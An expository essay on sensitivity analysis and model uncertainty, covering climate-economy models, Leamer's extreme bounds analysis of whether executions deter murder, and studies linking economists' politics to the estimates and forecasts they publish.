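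An extreme case is the model Y = X1 × X2, where the inputs are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For any fixed value of X1, the average of Y is 0 because the average of X2 is 0, so the first-order index of X1 is 0. But the variance of Y is 1, and once X2 is known, the remaining variance is X2², which is 1 on average, so the total index of X1 is 1. By symmetry, X2 has the same indices. An analyst who starts with both inputs at 0 and changes only one of them gets an output of 0 every time, and could easily conclude that neither input matters, although together they fully determine Y.

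Avoiding this mistake need not take much computation. In a design that Saltelli recommends for a first look, the analyst changes one input, keeps that change while altering the next, and continues through all the inputs, then repeats the process from another starting point. In his illustration with three inputs, this takes eight runs, compared with seven for the one-at-a-time design. Estimating the variance indices takes many more runs, but this is seldom an obstacle for a simple model such as DICE.

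Variance also summarises uncertainty poorly when the distribution is lopsided, as Anderson and colleagues point out. The distribution would be lopsided if a small chance of catastrophe dominated the losses. They therefore add a measure that compares the whole distribution of the output with its distribution once one input is known. The measure is half the average area between the two curves, and it is 0 only if knowing the input never changes the output's distribution. If X1 and X2 follow bell curves, this measure is above 0 for both, even though their first-order indices are 0.

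The choice of inputs to test matters as much as the choice of measure. Espagne, Perrissin Fabert and colleagues found in *Disentangling the Stern/Nordhaus Controversy* that, besides discounting, Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about how quickly technical progress would cut the cost of reducing emissions and how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Participants in the debate who varied only the discount rate were bound to conclude that it explained the disagreement.

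### Auditing the rest of the argument

A better sampling method can't reveal that a model answers the wrong question. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) therefore proposed *sensitivity auditing*, which also examines who commissioned the model, how they framed the problem and what the modeller left out. Their title comes from a character in an Italian novel who objects when a priest tries to confuse him with Latin, and they think mathematical models can be used to confuse people in the same way.

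Saltelli and colleagues give seven rules. An auditor should look for models used as rhetoric, for unstated assumptions, and for inputs whose uncertainty someone has understated to make the output look precise. Modellers should find the sensitive assumptions before their opponents do, and make their work transparent enough for others to repeat. The last two rules are to "do the right sums", which matters more than doing them accurately, and to vary all the assumptions together in a single analysis focused on the main question. They also want people outside the profession to take part, including people the policy affects.

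One application concerned Dutch power lines. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead lines. The government asked the national public health institute how many cases the lines would account for if they were the cause. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country where about 110 cases occur each year.

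De Jong and colleagues later identified 35 assumptions behind this figure, some of which the institute's report had not stated. At a workshop, experts including some from the institute ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result and scored how well each was supported. The most influential assumptions were among the worst supported, and the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all ranked first. The most troublesome assumptions were in figures the institute had taken from other disciplines.

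The government had explicitly asked how many cases there would be if the lines were the cause, and the institute answered that question. But a reader who sees only "0.5 cases a year" could take the cause as established. An ordinary sensitivity analysis could have varied the number of homes near the lines and made the estimate look thoroughly tested without testing the most important assumption, that the lines were the cause.

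An audit can weaken the case for a model without providing a replacement. Saltelli and colleagues mention another case, in which researchers listed 30 steps and assumptions in an estimate of the cost of a nuclear accident. The stakeholders largely rejected the model as a guide to policy, but somebody still had to decide how to allow for accidents. Scoring how well an assumption is supported also requires judgement, and people with an interest in the outcome can exaggerate uncertainty as well as hide it. For years, tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty about the harm from smoking. If audits only ever made regulators less certain, they would favour people who wanted no regulation.

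The European Commission nevertheless included sensitivity auditing in its guidelines for assessing policies. As Saltelli (2016) reports, the guidelines warn against "quantification at all costs" and acknowledge that some processes are too complex, or the data too sparse, for a meaningful numerical prediction.

### Who chooses the ranges

The ranges in a sensitivity analysis are assumptions too, and changing one of them can change which input appears to matter most. In the example with two damage curves, replacing the 5 per cent discount rate with 2 per cent, so that the choice is between 1.4 and 2, lowers the first-order index of the discount rate from 0.47 to 0.13 and raises that of the damage curve from 0.28 to 0.81. Two economists who calculate correctly can therefore reach different conclusions. One who considers 5 per cent indefensible will report that research on catastrophic damage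 matters most, while one who takes that rate seriously will report that discounting does.

Saltelli also warns that an analyst learns nothing about an input that stays fixed. If the analysis uses only the DICE curve, the discount rate accounts for all of the variance, whatever the truth about catastrophes.

Policy preferences create a further difficulty. The method needs a probability for every value of every input, and assigning a probability to a moral view about future generations is as hard as averaging such views. Saltelli and colleagues recommend, in the last of their rules, a single analysis that varies everything, including the scenario. For preferences, it seems better to break that rule and report a separate analysis for each position.

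Analysts can vary a model's structure only where somebody has built an alternative. They can do this on a small scale by choosing at random between two damage curves, or on a larger scale by running every defensible combination of such choices, as in multiverse analysis. Climate scientists have also compared whole models from different institutions. Twelve such models projected changes in England's summer rainfall by 2071-2100 ranging from a 60 per cent fall to a 10 per cent rise. In 2009 the UK Meteorological Office estimated its model's structural uncertainty from the differences between that model and those of other groups. It acknowledged that the result was probably a lower bound, because the models may share errors. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology goes further and argues that the spread of existing models isn't a probability distribution, since nobody drew them at random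 from all the models that could fit the evidence.

Sampling methods also cannot vary a factor that is missing from every model, as continuing technical progress was missing from the original World3.

Defenders of sensitivity analysis can answer that a stated range is at least open to challenge. According to American guidelines from 2002, which Saltelli quotes, the more important benefit of transparency is that the public can see how far a result depends on an agency's choices. The history of a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada supports this argument. The safety model for the site, which combined 286 smaller models, assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found traces of a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which suggested that water could travel about 3,000 millimetres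 a year. If that was right, all the sensitivity analysis within the original range was useless. But because the modellers had written the range down, anybody could see that the new evidence lay far outside it.

The mistake also had a structural cause that was harder to see. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water could run through cracks in it. A critic who suspects such an omission has to build the missing part and show what it changes, not just propose a different number. Simon Dietz and Stern later did this with Nordhaus's own model, DICE. They gave it different damage functions, which had about as little evidence behind them as the originals, and found that it could support urgent action too.

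## Five sets of prior beliefs about whether executions deter murder

In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States might prevent up to eight murders. The Supreme Court, which had in effect suspended the death penalty in 1972, cited his paper when it let executions resume in 1976, as Angrist and Pischke (2010) recount in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*. Critics argued that Ehrlich's result depended on which years and variables he included and on the form of his equation.

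In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), Edward Leamer used the question of whether executions deter murder to show how far an estimate can depend on prior beliefs. He imagined five researchers with different ideas about what causes murder, gave them all the same data, and calculated the highest and lowest estimates of the deterrent effect each could obtain. Economists call this method *extreme bounds analysis*.

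### What the regression estimates

A regression estimates how one quantity changes with another when certain other quantities stay the same. A researcher studying murder might write

murder rate = a + b × (risk of execution) + c × (unemployment) + error,

and have a computer find the values of a, b and c that bring the equation closest to the recorded murder rates. If b is negative, states with a higher risk of execution tend to have fewer murders than other states with the same unemployment.

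Leaving out a variable can change a regression's estimate. Suppose each execution deters 5 murders, but states with one more execution also have 8 more murders because they are poorer. A regression that omits poverty would estimate that each execution adds 3 murders. Including poverty solves that problem, but there is no natural limit to the other influences one could include. Leamer illustrated this by asking why, if the money supply might affect national income, the number of presidential sneezes might not affect it too.

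His data, from a study by his student Walter McManus, covered 44 states in 1950. Four variables described punishment: the probability of conviction, the probability that a convicted murderer would be executed, the typical time served, and whether the state had executed anyone in the previous few years. Another four described the economy, including income and unemployment, and six described the population, including the share aged 15 to 24 and whether the state was in the South.

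With all 14 variables in the regression, each execution appeared to deter 13.22 murders, with a standard error (how much an estimate typically varies by chance) of 7.2. Two standard errors either way gives a range from about 28 murders deterred to about 1 added, so even this regression didn't quite rule out an effect of zero.

### What each researcher could find

Each of the five researchers sorts the variables into important ones, which every regression must include, and doubtful ones, which the researcher may keep, drop or combine. The right winger treats only the punishment variables as important. The rational maximizer thinks that murderers weigh costs against benefits, and so treats both the punishment and economic variables as important. The eye-for-an-eye researcher treats only the risk of execution as important. The bleeding heart blames poverty for murder and doubts that punishment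 matters. The last researcher sees murder as a crime of passion, and treats the economic and population variables as important and the punishment variables as doubtful.

The estimates in the table are changes in the number of murders per execution, so negative numbers mean murders deterred.

| Researcher | Important variables | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Deterrence in every regression? |
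|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | -22.56 | -0.86 | Yes |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment, economy | -15.91 | -10.24 | Yes |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Risk of execution | -28.66 | 1.91 | No |
| Bleeding heart | Economy | -25.59 | 12.37 | No |
| Crime of passion | Economy, population | -17.32 | 4.10 | No |

Only the right winger and the rational maximizer can call deterrence a firm finding. The other three can each find a regression in which executions are associated with more murders, perhaps because executions brutalise society. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was "too fragile to be believed".

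The bounds show only how much the estimate moves when the researcher changes the variables, so a "firm" estimate can still be off because of chance error. The right winger's weakest estimate is less than one murder deterred, and a small chance error could move it past zero. The rational maximizer's estimates hardly depend on the doubtful variables, but they are still uncertain because they come from only 44 states.

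### How the bounds work

A researcher with two doubtful variables can try four obvious regressions by keeping both, dropping both, or dropping either one. Extreme bounds analysis also lets the researcher combine the two into a single index with any weights. In this invented example, both variables are associated with more murder when the regression includes them separately.

| Treatment of the two doubtful variables | Change in murders per execution |
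|---|---|
| Keep both | -8 |
| Drop the first | -14 |
| Drop the second | -2 |
| Drop both | -8 |
| Keep only the index (first + 2 × second) | -18 |
| Keep only the index (2 × first - second) | +2 |

The four ordinary regressions all show deterrence, but the full range runs from -18 to +2. Reporting only ordinary regressions could therefore make a finding look firmer than it is by this standard.

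One reason to allow every index is that the list of variables is partly a matter of convention. A researcher could describe a state's economy by the incomes of rich and poor families, or by the average of the two and the gap between them. Both pairs contain the same information, but dropping a variable from the first pair restricts the model differently from dropping one from the second.

The other reason is Bayesian. A researcher who calls a variable doubtful thinks its coefficient is probably near zero, but hasn't said how near, or how a mistake about one variable relates to a mistake about another. Each way of filling in these details gives a different estimate, and the bounds contain them all. Leamer thought that a researcher could reasonably centre a prior on zero, but that choosing one exact prior distribution was "whimsical".

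He wanted the same openness about every other choice. Economists, he wrote, fitted perhaps thousands of equations and reported the one or few they found pleasing. He proposed that they instead report how sets of assumptions lead to conclusions, under the slogan "The mapping is the message." If every assumption in a credible set gives much the same answer, researchers can report it. Otherwise they should suspend judgement or find reasons to narrow the set.

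### Are the bounds informative?

McAleer and Pagan (1985), in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, proved that the bounds are functions of the F-statistic, a standard measure of whether a group of variables improves a regression's fit. They concluded that the method gave no information beyond what traditional methods already provided. The formula for the two bounds is

(b + b₀)/2 ± ½√(kF(v - v₀)),

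where b is the estimate with every variable included, b₀ the estimate with all k doubtful variables dropped, and v and v₀ the squares of their standard errors, calculated with the same estimate of the random error. In the invented example, b and b₀ are both -8, kF is 10 and v - v₀ is 40, which gives -8 ± 10.

The bounds can still be useful, since few readers could work them out from the usual printed results. A more serious problem is that F grows, and the bounds move further apart, as the doubtful variables explain murder better. A wide range may therefore come from regressions that omit variables the data show to be important. Leamer partly dealt with this in a separate paper, where he used a narrower set of priors and still found the evidence on deterrence inconclusive.

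The formula also shows that two of the five researchers could never have reported a firm finding. The bleeding heart and the crime-of-passion researcher both list the risk of execution itself as doubtful, so they can drop it. Dropping it sets its effect at zero, so their ranges must include zero whatever the data. Since b₀ is zero for both of them, both ranges should be centred on half of -13.22, or -6.61, and they are. Only the eye-for-an-eye researcher's failure to find firm deterrence depends on the data, and that researcher's range passes zero by less than two murders. By the same formula, this researcher would get about -13.5 after dropping every doubtful variable, so the change of sign comes from much less obvious combinations of those variables.

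This supports McAleer and Pagan's other objection, that choosing which variables are doubtful is as arbitrary as choosing which regressions to report. Leamer had accepted that somebody must decide which sets of assumptions are worth reporting, and he advised researchers to anticipate their readers' opinions and to recommend their own. The five rows at least let readers find the beliefs closest to their own, which they can't do with a single published regression.

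The critics proposed a well-defined series of modelling steps instead. Leamer replied that this followed one ad hoc path through the possible models, and set coefficients to zero whenever they failed tests at arbitrarily chosen significance levels. He called his own approach global sensitivity analysis, a name also used for the sampling methods applied to climate models. He considered a conclusion sturdy only if the set of assumptions was wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of results was narrow enough to be useful.

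Ehrlich and Zhiqiang Liu replied in *Sensitivity analyses of the deterrence hypothesis* (1999). They applied extreme bounds analysis to standard models of demand, production and investment in education, and found that economists using this method would also reject basic economic theory as fragile. They then used theory to decide which variables to vary, and their results from similar data supported deterrence.

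The first part of their argument shows that a fragile estimate doesn't refute a theory, which Leamer's 1983 essay had in effect granted. He wrote that economists would routinely blame the regression if it showed people buying more of a good because its price rose, since their belief in the law of demand doesn't rest on that one dataset. The second part is less persuasive as a reply to Leamer. A researcher who lets economic theory choose the important variables has adopted something close to the rational maximizer's prior, and Leamer had already reported that deterrence looks firm under this prior. People who doubt that murderers weigh the consequences have no reason to accept that prior.

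### Better controls or a better comparison

None of the five researchers could deal with reverse causation. States with many murders may execute more people in response, and adding or dropping population variables doesn't reveal which causes which. Leamer said he had ignored this problem, so his bounds left out what may be the largest source of doubt.

Angrist and Pischke thought that economists should have concentrated on this problem. Ehrlich had tried to solve it with *instrumental variables*, which are supposed to change the risk of execution without affecting murder in any other way. His included population, the share of people who weren't white, and past spending on police, but he didn't explain why these met the condition. Angrist and Pischke wrote that they would have remained unsatisfied even if his results had survived every change of sample and functional form. They thought empirical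 economics had become more credible mainly because researchers now looked for real experiments, or for events that resemble them.

Angrist and Pischke reproduced a comparison of homicide rates in the United States and Canada over more than half a century. The two rates moved roughly in parallel, even though the United States suspended and then restored the death penalty. A reader can judge this comparison without agreeing on a list of 14 variables. But as Angrist and Pischke acknowledge, the effect of executions would have to be large to stand out from the yearly fluctuations.

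They also wrote that Leamer had not advocated randomised trials or a search for natural experiments. That seems a little unfair. Leamer divided the uncertainty in an estimate into chance error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and error from a faulty comparison, which doesn't. He wrote that if a roomful of people measure a coin with rulers, filling three more rooms is a silly way to improve the result, and it is time to use a micrometer. He wanted economists to put much more effort into finding different kinds of evidence.

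Leamer (2010) replied to the two economists in *Tantalus on the Road to Asymptopia*. He began by praising their case for experiments, but on reflection he thought they had overstated the benefits, because applying an experiment's result elsewhere still takes judgement.

Natural experiments also leave researchers with choices. Hashem Dezhbakhsh, Joanna Shepherd and a colleague used states' Republican vote shares in presidential elections as an instrument for executions, with a separate variable for each election. *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate* (Donohue and Wolfers, 2006) combined these into one variable, and the estimate changed from 18 lives saved per execution to more than 18 lives lost.

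### Averaging over regressions

Extreme bounds analysis gives a far-fetched regression the same weight as a sensible one, and one contrary result is enough to make a finding fragile. In 1997 the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected that almost nothing could pass such a test. He ran about two million regressions to study why some countries grow faster than others, and looked at where most of the estimates for each variable lay.

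*Model averaging* turns this idea into a single estimate. The researcher gives each model a prior probability, raises or lowers it according to how well the model fits the data, and then averages the models' estimates, using the updated probabilities as weights. Suppose two models end up equally probable. One estimates that each execution deters 13 murders, the other that it adds 5, and each estimate has a standard error of 5. The average is 4 murders deterred per execution. Its standard error includes both the difference between the two estimates and the chance error in each, so it is √(5² + 9²), or about 10.

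Ethan Cohen-Cole and colleagues applied this method to the newer deterrence studies in 2009. According to *Facts or Ideology* (Gerritzen and Kirchgässner, 2013), they found a large but imprecise deterrent effect and concluded that the strong results in the earlier work came mainly from particular choices of model. Unlike extreme bounds, averaging gives less influence to models that fit badly. But the researcher still decides which models to include and how probable each is at the start, and the average will have the direction of cause and effect wrong if all the models do.

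### The verdict on the deterrence studies

In 1978 a panel of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, concluded that the available studies provided no useful evidence on whether capital punishment deters murder, and asked for better data and methods. Later researchers followed individual states over many years. In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a second Council committee concluded that the research still could not show whether capital punishment increases homicides, reduces them or has no effect on them. It recommended that nobody use these studies to decide policy.

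The committee did not find that executions have no effect, and it was not asked whether capital punishment was good policy. One of its criticisms was that no study had accounted for other punishments, although the relevant question is whether execution deters more than, for example, life in prison without parole. Researchers also knew too little about how potential murderers see their risks. The Death Penalty Information Center's *National Research Council Concludes Deterrence Studies Should Not Influence Death Penalty* quotes the committee's chair, the criminologist Daniel Nagin, as saying that nothing was known about this.

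Manski and John Pepper, who edited the Council's report with Nagin, had written a paper also called *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* that started from weak assumptions and added stronger ones. Under the weakest, the data were consistent with the death penalty substantially increasing or decreasing homicide. Some of the stronger assumptions implied that having a death penalty law deters murder, and others that it leads to more murders. The paper maps assumptions to conclusions, as Leamer had wanted, and its assumptions concern cause and effect as well as which variables to include.

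Later work has not produced good evidence of deterrence. *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates* (Oliphant, 2022) compared each of four states that had halted executions with a weighted mixture of other states whose homicide rates had followed a similar path before the halt. Afterwards, homicide rates were lower in all four states than in their comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large deterrent effect, though it is weaker evidence about states that execute many people if the four had carried out few executions before the halt. In March 2026, the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts about Deterrence and Death Penalty* still described decades of research as having produced no credible evidence that the death penalty affects homicide rates.

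### Do authors' backgrounds predict their results?

Leamer's researchers were imaginary, but Gerritzen and Kirchgässner collected 102 statistical studies of deterrence published between 1975 and 2011. By their classification, 34 found a significant deterrent effect, 53 found either no effect or evidence too weak to justify the death penalty, and 15 drew no conclusion. They then tested whether a study's type of data, statistical method, country, year and journal, among other characteristics, predicted its conclusion.

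Only the authors' profession had a significant effect. The results imply that, excluding undecided papers, 29 of the 42 papers with an economist among the authors found deterrence, against 5 of the 45 without one. Guessing "deterrence" for papers with an economist and "no deterrence" for the rest would be correct for 69 of the 87, compared with 53 for always guessing "no deterrence".

They also showed how competent people could disagree so much. Using data from American states for 1960 to 2000, Dezhbakhsh and Shepherd had found a strong deterrent effect. But they had not adjusted the number of executions for population, which implied that one execution would deter 0.75 murders in Wyoming and 50 in California. When Donohue and Wolfers adjusted for population, the effect was no longer significant. Gerritzen and Kirchgässner then extended the data back to 1934 and dropped the variables for police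 and unemployment, and found that executions were weakly associated with more murders. They admitted that dropping unemployment was harder to justify. Even so, a respectable researcher might publish something like any of these versions.

Their explanation is that economists believe more strongly in incentives, and that researchers on both sides trust results that agree with what they already think. The belief in incentives would be a prior learned through training, and it need not involve any wish to see people executed. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Economists might differ from lawyers and sociologists in choices that the study recorded too coarsely, such as which variables they include. The effect of profession is also hard to separate from the preferences of journal editors, because economists mostly publish in economics journals. When Gerritzen and Kirchgässner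 used another team's classification for 75 of the papers, profession still mattered, but the evidence for its effect was weaker.

The pattern also can't show which profession is right, because criminologists could be influenced by a habit of expecting no deterrence, just as economists are by a belief in incentives. To separate the effect of belief from that of training or politics, someone would have to measure the researchers' views directly, preferably before they saw the data.

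## Economists' politics and the elasticities they publish

Few economists state their politics in their papers, but some give money to candidates or sign petitions, and both leave public records. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) used these records to test whether economists on the left and right publish different estimates of the same quantity. Many of the quantities were elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another changes by one per cent. Governments rely on elasticities when they set taxes and minimum wages.

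### Predicting politics from wording

Jelveh and colleagues matched the membership lists of the American Economic Association with federal records of political donations from 1979 to 2012. They also used the signatures on 35 petitions, such as those for and against the government's stimulus after the 2008 crisis. Of the 238 economists who appeared in both the donation and petition records and leaned clearly in at least one, 237 leaned the same way in both.

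This gave them 2,471 economists whose politics were known and who had written 20,029 of the papers in the collection. A computer program counted about 98,000 words and phrases in those papers and identified which ones were associated with each side. "Child care" and "post-Keynesian" were associated with the left, and "public choice" and "rent seeking" with the right.

Phrases like these mostly reflect an economist's field, since labour economists write about child care more often than finance professors do. Jelveh and colleagues therefore let the political leaning associated with a phrase vary by field. Using "transaction cost" suggests that an economist leans right in research on discrimination at work, but left in research on macroeconomic policy.

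To test the predictor, the researchers trained it on four-fifths of the economists, used it to predict the politics of the rest, and repeated this until every economist had been in the test group. The best version ranked a randomly chosen right-leaning economist above a randomly chosen left-leaning one 72 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a version that ignored fields and 50 per cent for guessing. The predictor is unreliable for any one person's politics, but it can still detect a difference between the averages of large groups.

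Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl found no divide between left and right in a survey of prominent economists' policy views. Jelveh and colleagues, however, found that their predictions of political leanings for 39 of the economists were correlated with the survey answers.

### Comparing politics with results

Jelveh and colleagues then predicted the politics of economists who had estimated quantities that matter for policy. They took the estimates from meta-analyses, which collect the published results on one question. The meta-analyses covered labour supply, minimum wages, job training, the effect of unions on productivity, and the pay gap between men and women.

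They reversed the sign of some estimates so that a higher number always supported a more conservative policy. A large labour supply elasticity, for example, counts as conservative because it means people work much less when taxes rise, which is an argument for low taxes. They then ranked each paper among those on the same topic and compared its rank with its authors' average predicted politics, on a scale from -1 (left) to 1 (right).

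The table gives the change in a paper's rank, in places out of 100, when its authors' politics move one unit to the right.

| Test | Change in rank | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, 237 papers | 21.0 | 8.6 |
| Politics predicted from authors' early papers only | 16.7 | 7.5 |
| Leaving out authors of known politics | 19.3 | 9.6 |
| Most accurate version of the predictor | 16.1 | 10.2 |
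| Directly observed politics, 46 papers | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Quantities without policy relevance, 262 papers | -1.2 | 9.7 |

The authors' predicted politics spanned 1.22 units, so the main result implies a difference of about 26 places in rank between the two ends of the sample. This tilt is noticeable, but politics accounts for at most about 4 per cent of the variation in the estimates once they are on a common scale. Errors in the predictor probably make the link look weaker than it is. When Jelveh and colleagues corrected for random errors, the change in rank rose to 57 places per unit, though with a standard error of 24.

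The result for quantities without policy relevance serves as a placebo test. If right-leaning economists simply preferred methods that give high numbers, the correlation should appear there too, but it is close to zero. This is reassuring, but the test has two weaknesses. The difference between 21.0 and -1.2 has a standard error of about 13 if the two samples are independent, so it falls just short of two standard errors. The placebo quantities also include the elasticity of labour demand, which is relevant to policy because it helps determine how many jobs a minimum wage destroys.

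Jelveh and colleagues describe their main estimates as all significant, but their results for the most accurate predictor are not significant when the outcome is a paper's rank. The direct evidence, which uses observed politics, is also thin. Moving from left to right, a change of two units, is associated with a difference of about 21 places, with a standard error of 14. That is compatible with no effect or a very large one. They give the size of this sample as 46 papers in one place and 31 in another, and they call the result insignificant in one passage and significant in a later one, though none of the four versions in their results table is significant.

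The article uses the observed-politics sample to answer an objection to its predictor. Economists whose results favour low taxes may pick up the vocabulary of low-tax campaigners, and the predictor would then classify them as right-leaning whatever their politics. Data on donations and petitions avoid that problem, but there are too few to settle the objection.

The overall pattern does not depend on a single favourable specification. Jelveh and colleagues ran 324 combinations of predictor, outcome measure and method, and 93 per cent found a positive link between right-leaning politics and conservative estimates, though only 29 per cent were both positive and significant. But when they shuffled the economists' politics at random 100 times, fewer than 1 per cent of the resulting datasets produced results as strongly positive as the real one.

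### From an elasticity to a top tax rate

Jelveh and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a formula for the best tax rate on the highest incomes, which they take from the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez:

t = 1/(1 + 1.5e).

Here e is the percentage by which top earners' taxable income rises when they get to keep 1 per cent more of each extra dollar. The 1.5 describes how incomes are spread among the highest earners. The larger e is, the more a high tax rate shrinks the income it applies to, and the lower the best rate is. An elasticity of 0.31, the average in a survey of labour supply estimates, gives a best rate of 1/(1 + 1.5 × 0.31), or 68 per cent.

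The economists who had estimated this kind of elasticity had predicted political scores from -0.55 to 0.09, with an average of -0.26, where higher scores are further right. Jelveh and colleagues assume that e rises by 0.367 for each unit to the right. On that assumption, e rises from about 0.20 at the left end of this range to 0.44 at the right end, and the best tax rate falls from 77 to 60 per cent.

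In a manuscript of the same article, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) had given the fall as 84 to 58 per cent, using a different version of the predictor that spread the same economists over a much wider range. The published article gives the new figures in its abstract and text but doesn't explain the change. The 0.367 also doesn't appear in the published table of main results, where the matching number is 0.279. The last row of the table below repeats the calculation with 0.279.

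| Version | Range of predicted politics | Elasticity | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 manuscript | -0.66 to 0.55 | 0.13 to 0.48 | 84% to 58% |
| 2024 article | -0.55 to 0.09 | 0.20 to 0.44 | 77% to 60% |
| 2024 article, using 0.279 | -0.55 to 0.09 | 0.23 to 0.41 | 74% to 62% |

The gap between the left-wing and right-wing ends is 26, 17 or 12 percentage points, depending on choices that have nothing to do with taxpayers. All three figures are projections from a line fitted to estimates on several topics, not differences between two actual papers about top incomes. The abstract is therefore misleading when it describes a move between the "most left-wing authored estimate" and the most right-wing one.

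The formula also contains a policy preference, because it finds the rate that raises the most money from top earners and gives no weight to what they lose. If a dollar in a top earner's pocket is worth g times as much to society as a dollar of revenue, the best rate becomes (1 - g)/(1 - g + 1.5e). With e at 0.31 and g at 0.3, the rate is 60 per cent. Someone who accepts the average elasticity but gives a little weight to top earners' losses therefore recommends the same rate as someone who gives them no weight and believes the estimate at the right-hand end.

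### Why politics and findings might go together

Jelveh and colleagues tentatively favour the explanation that economists' political preferences lead them, consciously or not, to particular findings. For example, an economist who dislikes high taxes could, without noticing, check a low elasticity estimate more closely than a high one. Sablik (2014), describing an early version of the research in *Economics and Ideology*, reports that the researchers did not conclude that economists were deliberately altering their results.

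Economists' findings could also shape their politics. A left-leaning economist who keeps finding that taxes discourage work may start donating to Republicans. The test with early papers counts against this, because politics predicted from the first half of an author's writing still correlates with the estimates, and predictions from the two halves are usually similar. But the test doesn't rule out an influence at the start of a career, when a student's first results might affect both their politics and their vocabulary.

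Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose two graduate schools each produce 100 economists. The first teaches a method that gives an elasticity of 0.4, and 80 of its graduates lean right while 20 lean left. The second teaches a method that gives 0.2, and 20 of its graduates lean right while 80 lean left. The right-leaning economists then average 0.36 and the left-leaning ones 0.24, which imply top tax rates of 65 and 74 per cent. Politics has influenced nobody's work in this example, and economists from the same school get the same estimate whatever their politics.

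Comparing economists who trained at the same place would expose this pattern. When Jelveh and colleagues check the elasticities, they adjust for when a paper appeared and whether it used American data, but not for where its authors studied. Even a comparison within one school would be incomplete, because students may choose a school for its politics. The same difficulty affects the deterrence studies, where economists reached different conclusions from other researchers.

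Nobody can assign political views to economists at random. Jelveh and colleagues acknowledge that anything that changed a person's politics for life would probably also affect whether they became an economist and what they studied. Experiments that give many researchers the same data can at least remove differences in the evidence.

If the cause is unknown, it is unclear how to correct for it. Jelveh and colleagues suggest that summaries of research could give more weight to results that go against a field's average politics. In the tax example, the authors' average political score is -0.26, and moving along the fitted line to a score of zero would raise the elasticity to about 0.41 and lower the best rate to 62 per cent. But zero is only the midpoint of a scale built from American donations and petitions, and there is no reason to expect the elasticity at that point to be the true one. The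 correction would make the estimate worse if left-leaning economists are more often right about taxes.

### Values and estimates in the 1996 survey

Elasticities are only one way for politics to affect advice. In the survey by Fuchs and colleagues, economists' policy views correlated more strongly with their values than with their estimates. The table gives the median strength of these correlations, ignoring their direction.

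| Correlation between | Labour economists | Public economists |
|---|---|---|
| Values and policy views | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Estimates and policy views | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Estimates and policy views, where theory links them | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Values and estimates | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Labour economists' values alone accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in their support for raising the minimum wage. Their estimates of how many teenagers would lose their jobs accounted for 2.5 per cent, and adding these estimates to the values barely improved the prediction.

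There were exceptions. Public economists' views on whether states should pay for schools depended mainly on how they thought this would affect test scores, and values had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for those estimates. Labour economists who blamed more of the pay gap between men and women on discrimination were more opposed to ending affirmative action, even among those with similar values. Evidence on test scores or discrimination might therefore change some economists' policy views.

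The last row of the table is closest to what Jelveh and colleagues studied. Values and estimates were only weakly related, but among labour economists 30 per cent of the correlations were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. The two studies are roughly consistent, since a link that accounts for 4 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. Both suggest that politics affects economists' advice more through their values than through their estimates.

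The survey can't show whether economists' values shaped their estimates or the reverse, and Fuchs and colleagues accept that either is possible. The replies may also be unrepresentative, particularly for labour economists, since only 39 per cent of those asked responded, compared with 66 per cent of public economists.

### The same statement under different names

Unlike a survey, an experiment can establish cause. In *Who Said or What Said*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with the same 15 statements on subjects such as globalisation, intellectual property and women in economics. For each participant, the researchers randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream one, or no one.

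Replacing the mainstream name with a less mainstream one reduced average agreement by 7.3 per cent, or 22 per cent of a standard deviation. Removing the name reduced it by 11.3 per cent. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so differences in training or politics between the groups can't explain these results. Yet 82 per cent of participants said a statement should be judged only by its content.

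It is less certain that ideology was the cause. If participants had mainly been reacting against the less mainstream authors' views, they should have agreed less with statements attributed to those authors than with unattributed ones, but they agreed more. Much of the effect therefore looks like deference to known names, especially mainstream ones. Javdani and Chang call this authority bias and think ideological bias was also present.

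A participant might also reasonably use the name as information, since a famous author may know more about the subject or may have meant something specific by a vague sentence. If so, the name should make participants more confident in their judgements and matter less to experts. In a 2019 version of the paper, Javdani and Chang reported that changing the names didn't affect confidence and influenced experts and non-experts similarly. They also found that the effects differed substantially between economists with different political views, which is their best evidence for ideology. The experiment shows how economists judge other people's claims, but it doesn't show that politics alters their own estimates.

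### Forecasts under presidents of both parties

Forecasts are easier to check than elasticities, because the official growth figures come out soon afterwards. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists at banks, consulting firms and universities. The newspaper names each forecaster, and Lakdawala says the data cover nearly 40 years and more than 300 economists. The researchers identified party affiliations from donations, voter registrations and jobs in party politics, as they explain in a passage reproduced by the blogger himaginary.

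When a Republican was president, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, relative to Democratic forecasters. Their forecasts of inflation and unemployment showed no such difference.

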